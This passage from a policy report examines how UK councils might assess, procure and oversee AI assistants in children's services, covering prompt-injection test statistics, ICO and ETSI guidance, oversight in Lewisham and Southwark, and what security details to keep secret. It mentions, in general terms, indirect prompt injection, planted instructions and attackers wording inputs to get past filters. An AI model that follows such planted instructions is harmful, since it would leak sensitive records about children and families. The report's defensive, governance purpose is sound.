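A tester would need about 6,000 attacks in a row without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. Anthropic's clean result for Claude Opus 5 came from 129 scenarios. The calculation is also too generous, because real attackers adapt. A supplier is therefore unlikely to have test results to justify the original design. The narrower design is easier to justify because an attacker can't extract an address that the assistant can't read, however the model behaves.

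Other findings would also support narrowing the deployment or refusing it:

| What the team finds | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| A name search does most of what staff asked for | Not buying the assistant |
| Staff need only the open case | Removing access to the other cases |
| The connector uses one account that can open every case | Refusing to connect the case system |
| The supplier's employees may read text that its software flags as abusive | Requiring an exemption, or keeping case notes out |
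| The supplier can't say where data goes at busy times | Rejecting the supplier |
| A high risk remains after every change | Consulting the ICO first, or stopping |

Councils can easily overlook that some suppliers automatically flag high-risk text for their employees to review. A child protection file describes abuse on many of its pages, so it could trigger this review. The Local Government Association says that a council can write an exemption into the contract.

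The guide also gives an invented example in which a council interviews four chatbot suppliers. One admits that it may briefly store data outside the UK and the EU when its system reaches capacity, so the council rejects that supplier. The guide says that not going ahead at all is also a "legitimate outcome" of an assessment. A council is more likely to reach that outcome if it does the assessment before signing a contract and announcing the savings.

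### The ICO's promised procurement guidance

At the end of May 2026 the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, told ministers that the ICO would publish a resource to help public bodies and smaller businesses check off-the-shelf, cloud-based AI tools before buying them, according to Lepper (2026) in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI*. Carey reports in *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* that Arnold called it a "transparency resource" in his letter to ministers. The ICO (2026) also announced guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI, and promised more details in a new AI strategy "in the coming months".

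The procurement resource does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's AI guidance products as forthcoming but did not name this one. The ICO's call for evidence on AI agents closed on 20 November, according to Heaton (2026) in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*.

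Until the resource appears, *Responsibly buying AI* is the closest substitute. It dates from April 2025, and one of its lead authors works at the ICO, as LOTI notes. The guide suggests asking bidders for:

- their own impact assessment
- a list of every company that will process the data
- their controls against attacks that extract personal data
- their procedure for a serious security incident

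A council should add a separate question about indirect prompt injection. It should also check the guide's passages on automated decisions against current law, because the guide predates the 2025 Act.

### What the ETSI standard asks for

ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a baseline for AI security, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The NCSC aligned its prompt injection advice with that version. Its successor, EN 304 223, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks it addresses and, according to ETSI (2026), covers suppliers, integrators and operators. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) sets out 13 principles in five phases. The right-hand column applies them to the children's services team.

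| Phase | Principles | For the team's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security; assess threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility | Decide which records it may read and who answers for it |
| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test | Get test results and a list of subcontractors |
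| Deployment | Communicate with users and affected people | Tell staff and families what it does |
| Maintenance | Keep up with updates and patches; monitor behaviour | Retest after each model change and read the logs |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly | Delete the index, the embeddings and stored memories |

The standard indicates who is mainly responsible for each principle, and one organisation can hold several roles. A council that buys a finished assistant is an operator, but if its staff build their own agent in Copilot Studio, it also takes on some of a developer's work.

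The ETSI standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Under the UK code, developers have to test systems for security before releasing them, and operators have to log what the system and its users do. Developers and operators share the duty to limit the system's permissions on other systems to those it needs.

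ETSI standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so a council that wants these duties to apply should put them in the tender. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms, and a council can ask to see the assessment. But because the principles are general, two suppliers could both conform while their products differ greatly in how often they follow a planted instruction.

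### Oversight in Lewisham and Southwark

Someone has to check that the assessment happens and the limits stay in force. In December 2026, Stein compared how two neighbouring London councils do this.

| | Lewisham | Southwark |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Exists, but unpublished | Published |
| Steering group | None | Monthly AI and Data Steering group |
| Reports to members | None on the council's own use of AI | Progress reported at the last four meetings of a shared IT service |
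| New projects | A technical group within IT approves them | The steering group checks them against policy, risk management and ethical standards |

Lewisham replied that its policy sets out controls on privacy, security, bias, accountability, transparency and human oversight. It said that information governance, IT and other corporate functions manage AI together, and that its oversight arrangements are still developing as its use of AI matures. No committee oversees AI. The functions that manage AI also monitor whether staff follow the policy. The technical group may or may not involve other departments when it approves a project.

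This arrangement could work well if the information governance staff are strong and IT consults them early, but nobody outside the council can tell whether it does. The evidence on Southwark is also limited because it comes from the council's own reports and from Stein, who writes for a local outlet that openly campaigns for more scrutiny. A monthly meeting does not prove that Southwark has cleaned up its shared folders.

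Southwark and Lewisham will soon have more to oversee because both are leaving Shared Technical Services, which supports IT and cybersecurity for them and Brent. Southwark will leave in March 2028 and Lewisham in October 2028. Moving mailboxes, files and permissions to new systems can easily give the wrong people access to a folder, so each council should redo its impact assessments before an assistant searches the new copies.

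### What can reasonably stay secret

A council has good reason to keep some details secret. An honest impact assessment lists weaknesses, including some the council has not yet fixed. An attacker would also benefit from knowing which events set off an alert, where the decoy files are and which outside addresses the assistant may contact.

Councils can publish much of the other information with little loss of security. Lewisham has already confirmed that its staff use Copilot, which is probably the single most useful fact for an attacker who wants to practise. Since the 19th century, cryptographers have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The same reasoning favours fixed limits over filters, because a rule that publication would defeat is weak. A limit such as blocking an assistant from sending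 email still works when outsiders know about it, but an outsider who learns how a filter works can word an attack to get past it.

The ICO, which handles confidential complaints, has published its *Internal AI use policy* (2025). Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot phase* notice lists what staff use the assistant for, including summarising emails and drafting briefings. The ICO did not have to disclose its alert settings to publish either document.

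Under freedom of information law, a council can withhold details that would help criminals or damage a supplier's commercial interests if the public interest favours secrecy, and release the rest of the document. It can't avoid the law by signing a non-disclosure agreement, and the Local Government Association advises councils to tell bidders this at the outset.

Security is an even weaker reason to withhold information from councillors than from the public, because a committee can discuss sensitive details in private. Councillors could ask in private which weaknesses remain unfixed, and in public whether an assistant can read child protection files and whether it can send anything without an officer's involvement. Stein does not say why Lewisham refused to release its policy. The council says security is one of six subjects in the policy, so it could probably publish most of the document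 and black out the rest.
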